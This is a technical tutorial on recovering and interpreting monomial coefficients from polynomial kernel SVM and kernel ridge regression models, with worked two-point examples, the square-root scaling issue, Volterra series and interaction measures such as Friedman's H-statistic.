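# Reading feature and interaction contributions from polynomial kernel expansions

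## Polynomial kernel models and what reading them means

A polynomial kernel model is a machine learning model that predicts a number, or a class such as "ill" or "healthy", from a polynomial in its inputs. Training software stores the model as a set of training examples with a weight for each, rather than as a polynomial, and computes a prediction by comparing the new case with those examples. Ordinary algebra recovers the polynomial exactly, as a list of terms such as x1, x1² and x1·x2, each with a coefficient. Whether these coefficients can be read as how much each input, and each combination of inputs, contributes depends on what one wants to know.

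### Linear models and products of inputs

A linear model multiplies each input, or feature, by a fixed weight and adds a constant:

f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

People can read such a model because each feature has its own term in the sum. Raising x1 by one unit changes the output by w1, whatever the value of x2. Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, start from this property. A feature's contribution is its weight times its value, so one can draw each feature as a scale, read off the points for a given patient and add them up. This drawing is called a nomogram. For a model of diabetes risk, their nomogram shows that glucose, a pedigree score and body mass index have the most influence.

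The price is that the effect of x1 can never depend on x2. A drug that helps older patients and harms younger ones is beyond a linear model in dose and age. The usual remedy is to multiply the two features together and treat the product as one more feature:

f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w12·x1·x2 + b

One more unit of x1 now changes the output by w1 + w12·x2, which depends on x2. This dependence is an interaction. The model is no longer linear in x1 and x2, but it is still linear in its weights, so the methods for fitting linear models still work. Adding squares and higher powers also keeps the model linear in its weights, and lets the output vary nonlinearly with a single feature.

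A monomial is a product of powers of the inputs, such as x1²·x2. *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels* (Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas, 2026) distinguishes a monomial's degree from its interaction order. The degree is the sum of the exponents, and the interaction order is the number of distinct features, so x1²·x2 has degree 3 and order 2.

Degree and interaction order are easy to confuse because "second-order term" can mean either. The monomial x1² has degree 2 but involves only one feature, so it describes a curve in x1 and no interaction. The monomial x1·x2 also has degree 2, but it involves two features, so its interaction order is 2. A model can therefore have many degree-2 terms and no interactions.

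### Kernels and the dual form

Writing out all the monomials soon becomes impractical. With 200 features, there are 200 squares and 19,900 pairwise products in addition to the features themselves. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, estimate that the feature space for a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 in 200 inputs has around a billion dimensions.

A kernel gets round this. It is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number, and that number equals the inner product of the two inputs after some transformation (multiply matching entries, then add). The polynomial kernel is

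k(x,z) = (c + γ x·z)^d

Here x·z is the inner product of the original inputs, γ is a scale and d is the degree. The constant offset c sets the relative weight of low-degree and high-degree terms. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, explain that this kind of kernel corresponds to an inner product over all monomials of degree up to d, or of degree exactly d if c = 0.

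With c = 1, γ = 1 and d = 2, the points (2,1) and (0,1) have inner product 2·0 + 1·1 = 1, so their kernel value is (1 + 1)² = 4. This calculation doesn't require squaring either point's individual features or multiplying them together.

Training does not need the full list of weights either, and the support vector machine (SVM) shows why. An SVM learns to separate two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It looks for weights that give every positive example a score of at least +1 and every negative example a score of at most −1. To allow for examples that miss these targets, it minimizes C times the total shortfall plus a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights. When there are more monomials than examples, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the penalty selects the set with the smallest sum of squares.

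(The penalty falls on the feature-space weights, which belong to monomials that the kernel has rescaled. With the settings above, the kernel works internally with √2·x1·x2 instead of x1·x2. The number in front of plain x1·x2 is the raw coefficient, and the two differ by a fixed factor.)

The best weights turn out to be a weighted sum of the transformed training examples. The model can therefore do without the monomials and use kernel comparisons alone:

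f(x) = Σ αi yi k(xi, x) + b

This is the dual form. Each xi is a training example, yi is its label and αi is a non-negative number that training determines. An example that exceeds the required score gets αi = 0 and drops out of the sum. The examples with αi above zero are the support vectors.

Kernel ridge regression is the other standard case. It predicts a number instead of a class and replaces the SVM's loss for shortfalls with the squared error, but keeps the penalty on the weights. *Kernel ridge regression*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, notes that the fit has a closed-form solution but is not sparse. In general every training example keeps a weight, so there is no small set of support vectors. The model is still a sum of the same form. Hofmann and colleagues state in their account of the representer theorem that this is true for any loss on the training examples,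 as long as the penalty grows with the length of the weight vector.

Van Belle and colleagues compare reading the dual form to a doctor judging a new patient by recalling earlier ones. The dual form does not show how much a feature such as blood pressure contributed, and standard software offers little help. When a user asked on the scikit-learn mailing list for the feature weights of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, the developer Mueller (2020), in *ask a question about weights for features in svc with rbf kernel*, replied, "There is no coef_ for kernel SVMs." (The attribute coef_ holds the weights of a linear model.) A polynomial kernel model does have a finite list of monomial weights that can be worked out, unlike a Gaussian kernel model.

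### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose there are two training points, (2,1) with label +1 and (0,1) with label −1, and the kernel is (1 + x·z)². The kernel value is 36 for the first point with itself, 4 for the second point with itself, and 4 for the two points together.

SVM training requires the αi yi to sum to zero, so both points get the same α. Both also end up exactly on their required scores, +1 and −1. The gap between the scores is α(36 − 4 − 4 + 4) = 32α, and it must equal 2, so α = 1/16. The constant b comes out as −1. (This assumes that C is at least 1/16.) The fitted model in dual form is

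f(x) = (1/16)(1 + 2x1 + x2)² − (1/16)(1 + x2)² − 1

and multiplying out the squares gives

f(x) = −1 + ¼x1 + ¼x1² + ¼x1·x2

A term's contribution at an input is its raw coefficient times the value of its monomial there. At a new input, (2,3), the contributions are 0.5 from x1, 1 from x1² and 1.5 from x1·x2. Together with the constant, they sum to 2, which matches the dual form, 64/16 − 16/16 − 1.

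### Three questions to put to a coefficient

Someone who sees the ¼ in front of x1·x2 might want to know what the fitted model computes, how much a feature matters to the model's predictions, or what is true of the process that produced the data. The expansion gives exactly what the model computes. Using it to answer the other two questions requires further choices that the coefficients do not specify.

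An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the fitted model computes, even if the model is wrong about the world. The expansion is faithful by construction because it uses no sampling or approximation. The two forms of the small model therefore agree at every input.

The terms add up to the score, but an SVM's decision uses only the sign of the score. Van Belle and colleagues convert the score to a risk with a logistic curve, and the contributions do not simply add on the risk scale. A coefficient is also not the effect of a feature, because changing x1 also changes x1². At (2,3), the slope of the small model in x1 is ¼ + ½·2 + ¼·3 = 2, eight times the coefficient of x1.

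Coefficients can't show how much a feature matters until the units are fixed. Changing x2 from metres to centimetres reduces the coefficient of x1·x2 from ¼ to 1/400 without changing the predictions. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* used a linear SVM to sort colours into two groups from two measures of cone contrast. The squared weights were 1 and 0.0045, a ratio of more than 200 to 1, but comparing them required normalising both variables before training.

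Contributions can depend on a reference point as well as on units. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a total among contributors. For a linear model, one version gives each feature its weight times its distance from the average. Someone therefore has to choose which population to average over, even when the model has no products or squares.

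Computing Shapley values also requires choosing how to handle correlated features. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, deliberately leaving out body mass index. The "interventional" Shapley value for body mass index, which breaks the links between features, was zero. The "observational" value, which keeps those links, was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with features that the model uses. I think these results are consistent, since interventional values reflect how the model uses its inputs, while observational values also reflect correlations in the data.

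Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version for explaining to a loan applicant why a bank's model turned them down. In their test, moving the features it ranked highest to their averages cut the predicted odds of default much faster than doing the same with the other version's top features. The arithmetic comes close to guaranteeing this result, because the test measured the model's own output.

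The coefficients are weakest as evidence about the process that generated the data, which is also where readers are most tempted to rely on them. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models (2025)* gives an example with two inputs, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is the signal of interest and d is a disturbance. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal perfectly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although x2 carries no signal and only cancels the disturbance in x1.

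Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and suppressors occur in ordinary problems. *Explainable AI needs formalization (2024)* describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may need to correct for that rise by giving age a weight. A doctor who took that weight as evidence that the disease is related to age would be wrong.

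One fix is to compute each feature's covariance with the model's output, which *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables (2023)* attributes to Haufe and colleagues. This works in the example with s and d, where x2 has zero covariance with the output if s and d are independent. But computing a covariance requires a data distribution, which the list of coefficients does not supply.

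Soto-Larrosa and colleagues point out that classifiers with nearly identical test accuracy can differ markedly in how much they rely on single features or on interactions, so good predictions do not show what a model relies on either.

The small model makes the difficulty plain. Fit the same two points by kernel ridge regression in its basic form, which has no separate constant b, and let the strength of the penalty shrink towards zero. The result is

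f(x) = −¼ + ¼x1 − ½x2 + ¼x1² − ¼x2² + ¼x1·x2

This model also gives exactly +1 at (2,1) and −1 at (0,1), but at (2,3) it gives −1, where the SVM gave 2. The SVM has no term in x2 alone, while this model has two, both negative. They differ because the SVM's constant b is unpenalised, whereas in the ridge model the same value must come from penalised terms and is split among the constant, x2 and x2².

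Each expansion accurately represents its own model, but neither is evidence about x2, because x2 = 1 at both training points. This is also true of the interaction on which the two models agree. The function x1 − 1 fits both points perfectly without an interaction, so the coefficient of ¼ on x1·x2 comes from the kernel and the penalty, not from evidence about x2 in the data.

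## How a kernel expansion becomes a list of monomial coefficients

Multiplying out two squares by hand turned the small SVM into a polynomial. The same algebra works for any polynomial kernel, with any number of features and support vectors. It gives a separate formula for each coefficient, so one can compute the coefficient of x1·x2 without computing the others.

### Multiplying out the kernel

With two features and degree 2, the kernel is a product of two identical brackets:

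k(x,z) = (c + γx1z1 + γx2z2)·(c + γx1z1 + γx2z2)

To multiply it out, pick one term from each bracket, multiply the two picks, and add up the results over all possible picks. Picking γx1z1 twice gives γ²x1²z1². Picking γx1z1 from one bracket and γx2z2 from the other gives γ²x1x2z1z2. There are two ways to do that, so this product appears twice. The full result is

k(x,z) = γ²·x1²·z1² + γ²·x2²·z2² + 2γ²·x1x2·z1z2 + 2cγ·x1·z1 + 2cγ·x2·z2 + c²

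Every term in the expansion is a constant times a monomial in x times the same monomial in z. The rewriting depends on this form, because the factor in the new input x can be handled separately from the factor in the stored example z.

For a general degree d there are d brackets, and the multinomial theorem does the counting. Take a monomial with exponents e1, …, ep, whose degree is n = e1 + … + ep. To produce it, n of the brackets must supply a feature and the other d − n must supply c. The number of ways to arrange this is the multinomial number d!/((d−n)!·e1!·…·ep!). Each c that one picks brings a factor c, and each feature brings a factor γ. So the constant in front of the monomial, written κ here, is

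κ = d!/((d−n)!·e1!·…·ep!) · c^(d−n) · γ^n

Dalla Libera, Carli and Pillonetto (2019) write out the cubic kernel with two features and c = γ = 1 in *A novel Multiplicative Polynomial Kernel for Volterra series identification*. The constants are 1 for x1³, 3 for x1²·x2, 3 for x1², 6 for x1·x2 and 3 for x1. These match the formula, which gives 3!/(1!·1!·1!) = 6 for x1·x2.

The last step is to put each support vector xi in the place of z, multiply by its signed weight αi yi, and add. The monomial in x is the same in every one of these products, so it comes outside the sum, and a single number is left in front of it:

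raw coefficient = κ · Σ αi yi m(xi)

Here m(xi) is the value of the monomial at the support vector xi. A moment is the average of a product of powers, such as the mean of x1² or of x1·x2. The sum is a weighted moment of the support vectors, with some negative weights. The constant b is added to the constant term. For kernel ridge regression, the fitted dual weights replace αi yi and nothing else changes.

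The feature-space weight comes from the same constants. A kernel is an inner product, so the transformation of x and the transformation of z must be identical, and κ has to be split evenly between them. Each side gets √κ. The kernel's internal feature is therefore √κ·m(x), and its weight is

feature-space weight = √κ · Σ αi yi m(xi)

The raw coefficient is √κ times the feature-space weight. They are equal only when κ = 1 (or when both are zero).

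### A worked example

The two training points used earlier, (2,1) and (0,1), have the same x2, which made the model uninformative about x2. Moving the negative point to (1,−1) removes that defect. Keep the kernel (1 + x·z)², and give the two points signed weights of +1 and −1 so that the numbers stay whole:

f(x) = (1 + 2x1 + x2)² − (1 + x1 − x2)² − 13.5

For x1·x2, the constant κ is 2. The monomial equals 2·1 = 2 at the positive point and 1·(−1) = −1 at the negative one, a difference of 3. The raw coefficient is 2·3 = 6, and the feature-space weight is √2·3 ≈ 4.24. The other monomials work the same way.

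| Monomial | κ | Value at (2,1) | Value at (1,−1) | Difference | Raw coefficient | Feature-space weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1² | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x1·x2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 6 | 4.24 |
| x2² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| x2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |

The polynomial is

f(x) = 3x1² + 6x1·x2 + 2x1 + 4x2 − 13.5

The function f equals 18.5 at (2,1) and −18.5 at (1,−1). An SVM trained on these two points would give +1 and −1, with α = 2/37 for both points, provided C is at least 2/37. So f is the SVM solution multiplied by 18.5 (37/2), which doesn't change the sign of any score or the ratio between any two coefficients.

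The kernel allows an x2² term, but its coefficient here is zero because x2² equals 1 at both points and the two values cancel. A zero in the list can result from such a cancellation alone, so it doesn't show that the square of x2 has no bearing on the class.

### Which of the two numbers to use

Computing a prediction from the plain inputs requires the raw coefficients, but training penalised the feature-space weights. In the example, the squares of these weights add up to 9 + 18 + 2 + 8 = 37. The kernel values give the same total, 36 + 9 − 2 × 4 = 37, where 36 is the value for the positive point with itself, 9 is the value for the negative point with itself, and 4 is the value for the two points together. Comparing the two totals is a quick check on any expansion.

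In the penalty as Dalla Libera and colleagues state it, each raw coefficient adds its square divided by κ. The 6 on x1·x2 thus adds 36/2 = 18, while a 6 on x1² would add 36. A polynomial kernel penalises mixed terms lightly, whether or not the data contain interactions. Dalla Libera and colleagues object to this and give the target x1³ + x1²·x2 + 0.5 as an example. The cubic kernel's largest constant, 6, belongs to x1·x2, which does not occur in the target. They propose a kernel that is a product of d linear kernels, each with its own adjustable scale for every feature, so that the fit can favour some monomials over others.

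Could one simply leave out the square roots? Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *Training and Testing Low-degree Polynomial Data Mappings via Linear SVM*, point out that the √2 is there only to give the inner product a simple form. Someone who trains on an explicit list of monomials, without a kernel, is free to drop it. But the penalty then falls on different quantities and the fitted model changes. With plain monomials, the SVM for the same two points is proportional to

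3x1² + 3x1·x2 + x1 + 2x2 + constant

The coefficient of x1·x2 was twice that of x1², and the two are now equal. Both models separate the two points with scores of exactly +1 and −1.

Accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between them. Chang and colleagues dropped the √2 in a program that parses English sentences, and it linked 91.71% of words to the correct head word, compared with 91.67% using the ordinary degree-2 kernel. The two runs also differed in other settings, so this isn't a clean test of the √2. Before treating a large interaction coefficient as a discovery, it helps to check how much of it came from κ.

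Chang and colleagues also prove that the offset c can be fixed at 1 without losing any models. A kernel with offset c and scale γ is c^d times a kernel with offset 1 and scale γ/c, and the two give the same fitted model if C is multiplied by c^d when training with the offset-1 kernel. For instance, (4 + 4x·z)² is 16 times (1 + x·z)². Training with the larger kernel, with C adjusted to match, gives the same function and so the same raw coefficients, but every feature-space weight is a quarter of what it was. The raw coefficients therefore depend only on the fitted function, while the feature-space weights also depend on the kernel used to train it.

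The choice also affects how terms rank by size. The term x2 ranks above x1² by raw coefficient (4 against 3) but below it by feature-space weight (2.83 against 3).

### Coefficients as differences between the classes

Because yi is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the sum in the formula splits into a positive part and a negative part. In 2019 Vinge and McKelvey, in *Understanding Support Vector Machines with Polynomial Kernels*, used this split to give SVM coefficients a statistical meaning. They collect the degree-2 coefficients in a matrix, with the squares on the diagonal and the products off it. This matrix is a weighted sum of products of features over the positive support vectors, minus the same sum over the negative ones. In the example, with the plain squares and products that they treat first, the matrices are

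[4 2; 2 1] − [1 −1; −1 1] = [3 3; 3 0]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The two off-diagonal 3s both multiply x1·x2, which accounts for the 6.

An SVM with a constant b gives the two classes the same total weight, so each coefficient is proportional to the difference between the two classes' weighted averages of its monomial. The coefficient of 6 on x1·x2 is positive because that product is higher at the positive support vector (2) than at the negative one (−1). The degree-3 coefficients compare the classes on coskewness (joint lopsidedness) and the degree-4 coefficients compare them on cokurtosis (joint extremes), in both cases without subtracting the mean or dividing by the spread.

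This reading is correct, but the averages cover only the support vectors, so they leave out every example that lies safely on its own side of the decision boundary. If the classes are ill and healthy patients, the coefficient of x1·x2 compares borderline ill patients with borderline healthy ones (plus any that the model gets wrong). Vinge and McKelvey suggest looking for strong correlations between features among the support vectors, but these correlations may not hold in the class as a whole.

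They also compare the quadratic SVM with quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which fits a normal distribution to each class and assigns a new case to the class under which it is more likely. Like the SVM's score, the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is a quadratic polynomial whose degree-2 part is a difference between two matrices, one per class. But QDA inverts its matrices, subtracts them in the opposite order, and measures spread around each class's mean rather than around zero, as the SVM does.

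Inverting and reversing the order partly cancel each other out. For a single feature with mean zero in both classes, both methods give x1² a positive coefficient when the positive class has the larger variance. With more features, the methods agree less closely. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, with a correlation of 0.5 in the positive class and 0 in the negative class. The degree-2 part of QDA is −0.17x1² − 0.17x2² + 0.67x1·x2. A plain difference of moments, with every example weighted equally, is x1·x2 alone.

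Vinge and McKelvey interpret the SVM as internally building a sparse model of the two populations, somewhat like a pair of normal distributions. This seems to go further than the evidence supports. Any two quadratic classifiers have the same algebraic form, and the SVM makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. It can also be fitted to too little data to estimate a distribution. QDA needs at least one more example per class than there are features, so it could not be fitted to the two-point example, but the SVM can be, with one support vector on each side.

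The numbers the paper prints for the common kernel (c + x·z)² are feature-space weights, although it presents them as coefficients in the original space. They include a factor of √2 for products and √(2c) for single features. In the example, these factors give 4.24 for x1·x2, 1.41 for x1 and 2.83 for x2, which matches the last column of the table. Multiplying the weights by the plain monomials at (2,1) and adding the terms gives 26.1, but the correct sum, before the constant, is 32. To get the raw coefficients, one has to multiply by each square-root factor a second time.

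For the cubic kernel, the paper gives √3 as the factor for every mixed degree-3 term. This is correct for x1²·x2, where κ = 3, but a product of three different features has κ = 6, so the factor should be √6.

### Origins in the Volterra series

The polynomial form is much older than the kernel. Franz and Schölkopf (2006), in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression*, trace it to Vito Volterra, who in 1887 extended the standard description of linear systems by adding polynomial terms of increasing degree. In a Volterra series for sampled signals, the features are the input's recent values, and the degree-n part is a weighted sum of all products of n of those values. The series resembles a Taylor series, except that the output can depend on past inputs as well as the present one.

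Engineers wanted the coefficients because they describe how a device distorts a signal, but estimating them was hard. The classical method, which Lee and Schetzen published in 1965, correlates the system's output with products of its inputs. It requires the input to be Gaussian noise and typically needs tens of thousands of measurements.

A polynomial kernel equals an inner product of monomials, and Poggio used this equality to estimate Volterra models in 1975. Franz and Schölkopf developed it into a general method. They fit the Volterra series by kernel regression, so the computation needed for fitting does not grow with the degree, and then collect terms to recover the coefficients. When they modelled the brightness of a computer monitor from neighbouring pixels, the correlation method's test error was orders of magnitude higher than that of regression, and it was still higher with 1,000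 training examples.

They concede that Gaussian kernels often predict better, but give two reasons for keeping polynomial kernels. First, the solution converts directly into Volterra coefficients, many of which have a known meaning in signal processing. Second, the series separates effects by how many input values combine to produce them.

Volterra coefficients can mislead a reader because the series conventionally lists x1·x2 and x2·x1 as separate products with equal coefficients. The 6 in the example would therefore appear as two 3s, and a product of three different features appears six times, each with a sixth of its raw coefficient.

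The square-root problem also occurs in Franz and Schölkopf's printed formula for the coefficients. They write their kernel as a sum of terms an²·(x·z)^n, but the formula multiplies by an only once, which gives feature-space weights. The raw coefficients need an². For (1 + x·z)², a1 is √2, so the printed formula would give x1 and x2 coefficients of 1.41 and 2.83 instead of 2 and 4. Sirotko-Sibirskaya, Franz and Dickhaus repeat the single-factor formula in *Volterra bootstrap* (2020), where they use the method with a ridge penalty to simulate time series. The safest course with any published formula or software is to compare the expanded polynomial with the model's own prediction at a few inputs.

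### What a full expansion costs

After training fixes the dual weights, computing each coefficient takes one pass through the support vectors. The total work is roughly the number of support vectors times the number of monomials. A full expansion requires a lot of computation because the number of monomials grows quickly with the number of features and the degree.

Mechanical expansion treats x1·x2 and x2·x1 as different terms, so p features give p^n ordered products of degree n. *Sparse Volterra and Polynomial Regression Models* (Kekatos and Giannakis, 2013) keeps only one copy of each distinct product. That leaves C(p+n−1, n) monomials of degree n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and C(p+d, d) monomials of degree 0 through d. For two features and degree 2, the full list shrinks from 7 entries to 6. Merging duplicates preserves the polynomial only if their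 coefficients are added together.

The Python package *ExplainPolySVM*, available on PyPI, carries out the whole procedure for SVMs trained in scikit-learn. According to its project page, merging duplicate terms reduces their number by a factor of d!. This is the maximum reduction, since pure powers such as x1² have no duplicates. With 256 features and degree 5, the factor is about 115, close to the maximum of 120. On the same page, the developers still advise against using large numbers of features or high degrees, because of memory use and because the resulting list would be too long to read. Vinge, Byttner and Lundström (2025) describe the method behind the package in *Expanding Polynomial Kernels for Global and Local Explanations of Support Vector Machines* and stress that it is exact for interactions of any order.

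In ridge regression, fitting the monomials directly gives the same coefficients as training with a kernel and then expanding. Kekatos and Giannakis write the solution both ways. Fitting directly requires inverting a matrix with a row for every monomial. The kernel method requires inverting a matrix with a row for every training example, then multiplying the result by the monomial values, which is the expansion step. The sensible choice therefore depends on whether there are more monomials or more examples.

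Researchers working on language used expansions for speed well before anyone offered them as explanations. Chang and colleagues credit Isozaki and Kazawa with an early version in 2002. An expanded model only looks up the monomials that are non-zero for a new case, instead of comparing that case with every support vector. On 14,461 test documents, Chang and colleagues needed 108 seconds with the degree-2 kernel and 1.1 seconds with explicit monomials.

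Data with many zeros also keep the list manageable. The largest of the training sets for their grammar program had 46,155 features, most of them recording the presence of a particular word, and a typical example had only about 13 that were not zero. Most pairs of words never occurred together, so only 1,438,456 monomials received a non-zero weight, out of roughly 1.07 billion. Chang and colleagues estimate that storing the full list would take almost 20 gigabytes. (At eight bytes per number, 1.07 billion distinct monomials come to about 8.5 gigabytes, so their figure probably counts each product twice.)

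Without such structure, the list stays long. On images of handwritten 3s and 8s with 752 features, their degree-2 model had non-zero weights on 153,564 of 283,881 monomials. When they penalised absolute values instead of squares, and also squared the loss, only 650 weights were non-zero and accuracy rose slightly, from 99.29% to 99.50%. Because these changes produce a different model, the shorter list does not summarise the first one.

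There is a cheaper option for readers who only want to know how much each degree contributes to a prediction. All the terms of degree n together equal

C(d,n) · c^(d−n) · γ^n · Σ αi yi (xi·x)^n

and computing this takes about as much work as an ordinary prediction. Take the running example at the input (2,3). Its inner products with the two support vectors are 7 and −1. The degree-1 terms contribute 2·(7 + 1) = 16 and the degree-2 terms contribute 49 − 1 = 48. The table's coefficients give the same totals, 4 + 12 and 12 + 36. HTWG Konstanz's *Implicit Wiener Series for Higher-Order Image Analysis* shows a related split for simple pictures, using a version of the series whose parts are uncorrelated with one another. The third-degree part matters only at crossings, corners and the ends of lines.

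Sometimes a small part of the list is enough. Franz and Schölkopf tested their method on a simulated system that takes a weighted sum of the 256 pixels in an image patch and raises it to the fifth power. Its degree-5 part has about 9.5 billion distinct monomials, and they note that the complete list would be hard to interpret even if one had it. So they evaluated the degree-5 part at 256 artificial images, each with one pixel set to 1 and the rest to 0. Every mixed product is zero for such an image, so the result is the coefficient of that pixel's fifth power. With a model fitted to 2,500 noisy examples, the fifth roots of these coefficients gave a recognisable picture of the original pixel weights. This worked because they knew in advance that the system was a single weighted sum raised to a power. For a model of unknown form, the 256 pure-power coefficients would give no information about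 the interactions.

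## How terms are ranked and single predictions explained

Once a model is in expanded form, one can explain a single prediction by listing the term contributions at that input. The polynomial of the running example is

f(x) = 3x1² + 6x1·x2 + 2x1 + 4x2 − 13.5

At (2,1), x1² contributes 12, x1·x2 contributes 12, and x1 and x2 contribute 4 each. Adding the constant of −13.5 gives the score, 18.5.

The list holds for that input only. At (1,−1), the contributions are 3 from x1², −6 from x1·x2, 2 from x1 and −4 from x2, which total −5. The rest of the score of −18.5 is the constant, which is the same for every input. Comparing (1,−1) with (2,1) may therefore better explain why the model put (1,−1) in the negative class. The two scores differ by 37, of which x1·x2 accounts for 18, x1² for 9, x2 for 8 and x1 for 2.

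The package ExplainPolySVM draws these lists as waterfall charts, in which each bar starts where the previous one ended. An earlier version of its PyPI page has an example with three features. The positive class fills a solid tube and the negative class a hollow tube around it, with a small overlap. The third feature, position along the tube, carries no information about the class. A cubic kernel gives 19 terms besides the constant, and the model classifies about 92% of test cases correctly.

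One test case lies at (0.356, −1.352, 0.592), well inside the hollow tube, and gets a score of −4.6. The square of the second feature makes the largest contribution, as expected from the geometry, because the classes differ in their distance from the axis and this case is far from the axis mainly in the second feature.

### Three ways to rank the terms

Ranking terms by their importance to the whole model requires a single number per term. At least three measures could be used, and they can rank the terms differently. The last column of this table shows each term's mean absolute contribution over the two training points.

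| Term | Raw coefficient | Feature-space weight | Average size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | 6 | 4.24 | 9 |
| x1² | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| x2 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 |
| x1 | 2 | 1.41 | 3 |

The term x2, which ranks above x1² by raw coefficient and just below it by feature-space weight, falls well below it by average contribution.

The raw coefficient is the change in the score when the monomial's value rises by one and the other monomials stay fixed. It is useful for writing down or recomputing the model. As a measure of importance, it depends on the units, as Vinge and McKelvey warn, so people often standardise the inputs first to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The monomials can still differ in scale. For example, if a standardised feature is normally distributed, its cube has a standard deviation of about 3.9.

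The square of a term's feature-space weight measures what the term adds to the training penalty. It also equals the sum of the term's contributions at the support vectors, each multiplied by that vector's signed weight αi yi. In the example, the signed weights are +1 and −1, so the sums are 18, 9, 8 and 2, the same numbers that made up the gap of 37 between the two scores. Ranking terms by feature-space weight therefore shows which ones most separate the support vectors of the two classes, without taking the other training examples into account.

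Soto-Larrosa and colleagues divide each squared weight by the sum of all the squared weights to get its share. Their kernels use a different family of polynomials, but the same calculation works here. In the running example, x1·x2 has 18/37 of the total, or 49%. Adding the shares by degree gives 73% for degree 2 and 27% for degree 1, while adding them by interaction order gives 51% for single features and 49% for the pair. Grouping becomes necessary as models grow. With six inputs and powers up to 5 in each, Soto-Larrosa and colleagues count 46,656 coefficients.

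They also measure how much each variable contributes to the model, alone or through interactions. In the example, the terms containing x1 account for 78% of the total and those containing x2 for 70%. These add up to more than 100% because x1·x2 counts toward both.

The average size of a term's contribution shows how far the term moves the scores of a particular group of cases, so it changes with the group. For a population clustered around (0.5, 0.5), the contributions would be near 2 for x2, 1.5 for x1·x2, 1 for x1 and 0.75 for x1². The term x2 would rank first and x1² last, although the model is the same.

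Ranking by average size also gives a high rank to a term that adds 10 to every score, even though that term does nothing to distinguish one case from another. The standard deviation of the contribution avoids this, so it is usually the better choice for explaining why the model treats cases differently. Over the two training points, it is 9 for x1·x2, 4.5 for x1², 4 for x2 and only 1 for x1, whose average size was 3.

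### ExplainPolySVM and Friedman's H-statistic

Vinge and colleagues present their method as requiring less computation than general-purpose methods, which often stop at interactions between two features to limit computation. ExplainPolySVM appears to rank terms by raw coefficient. Its PyPI page describes importance in terms of a "compressed linear version" of the model, and its charts for single predictions show terms that add up to the score, which requires raw coefficients. A user can check this by running the package on the two-point example, where x1·x2 has a raw coefficient of 6 and a feature-space weight of 4.24.

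The main example on the page uses artificial data with five inputs. With the inputs numbered from 1, the formula behind the classes is

0.5x1·x2 − 0.5x1·x3 − 0.15x4² + 0.1(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5) + noise

and a case belongs to the positive class if the result is above −1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the classes overlap. An SVM with a cubic kernel reached 95.7% accuracy on held-out data.

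With artificial data, the right answer is known. A cubic kernel on five inputs allows 55 terms besides the constant, and the formula uses eight of them. A good ranking should put x1·x2 and x1·x3 at the top, with opposite signs and similar sizes, and leave the 47 unused terms near zero. Accuracy alone doesn't establish this, since a model can predict well with some of its weight on the wrong terms. Vinge and colleagues judge the explanations from their experiments reasonable and easy to interpret. They add that on their artificial dataset Friedman's H-statistic "requires extra care" to be useful.

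The H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in 2008, measures interaction in any kind of model. It starts from partial dependence, which is the model's average output when one fixes the chosen features and lets the others vary as they do in the data. For two features, it compares their joint partial dependence, PD12, with the sum of their separate ones:

H² = Σ [PD12(x1,x2) − PD1(x1) − PD2(x2)]² / Σ PD12(x1,x2)²

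Each partial dependence is first shifted to have mean zero, and the sums are taken over the data points. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) describes H² as the share of the joint function's variation that an additive model does not explain.

The running example shows how far H can differ from a coefficient. Suppose the four inputs (2,1), (2,−1), (1,1) and (1,−1) are equally common. Their scores are 18.5, −13.5, 1.5 and −18.5. Around the mean, the separate effects of x1 and x2 are ±5.5 and ±13, which leaves ±3 for the interaction. So H² = 9/(30.25 + 169 + 9) ≈ 0.04, and H is about 0.21. The interaction looks weak by this measure, even though its term has the largest coefficient, because x1 averages 1.5 in this group and most of 6x1·x2 therefore behaves like 9x2. H measures only what remains after that part is assigned to x2, so a low H doesn't mean the coefficient is wrong.

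H is also a ratio, which makes small interactions look large when the separate effects are small too. In the five-input formula, if the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, the H-statistic for x1 and x2 is 0.96. If a fitted model also had a spurious term of 0.05x2·x5 from noise, that term's coefficient would be a tenth of the true interaction's, but H for x2 and x5 would be 0.33. Without the separate effects of x2 and x5, it would be 1.

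This probably explains a wrong ranking in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), which fitted boosted decision trees to simulated data with a true interaction between x1 and x2. The H-statistic ranked two other pairs highest, x8 with x9 and x7 with x10, although none of those four features is in the true model.

*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) also warns that correlated features can bias the partial dependence curves and so inflate H. A related version of the statistic compares one feature with all the others together. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that this version has the same extrapolation problem as partial dependence, which evaluates the model at combinations of features that the data may not contain. *Interpretable Machine Learning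 for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out that H can exceed 1, although several accounts place it between 0 and 1. Values above 1 can occur when features are correlated.

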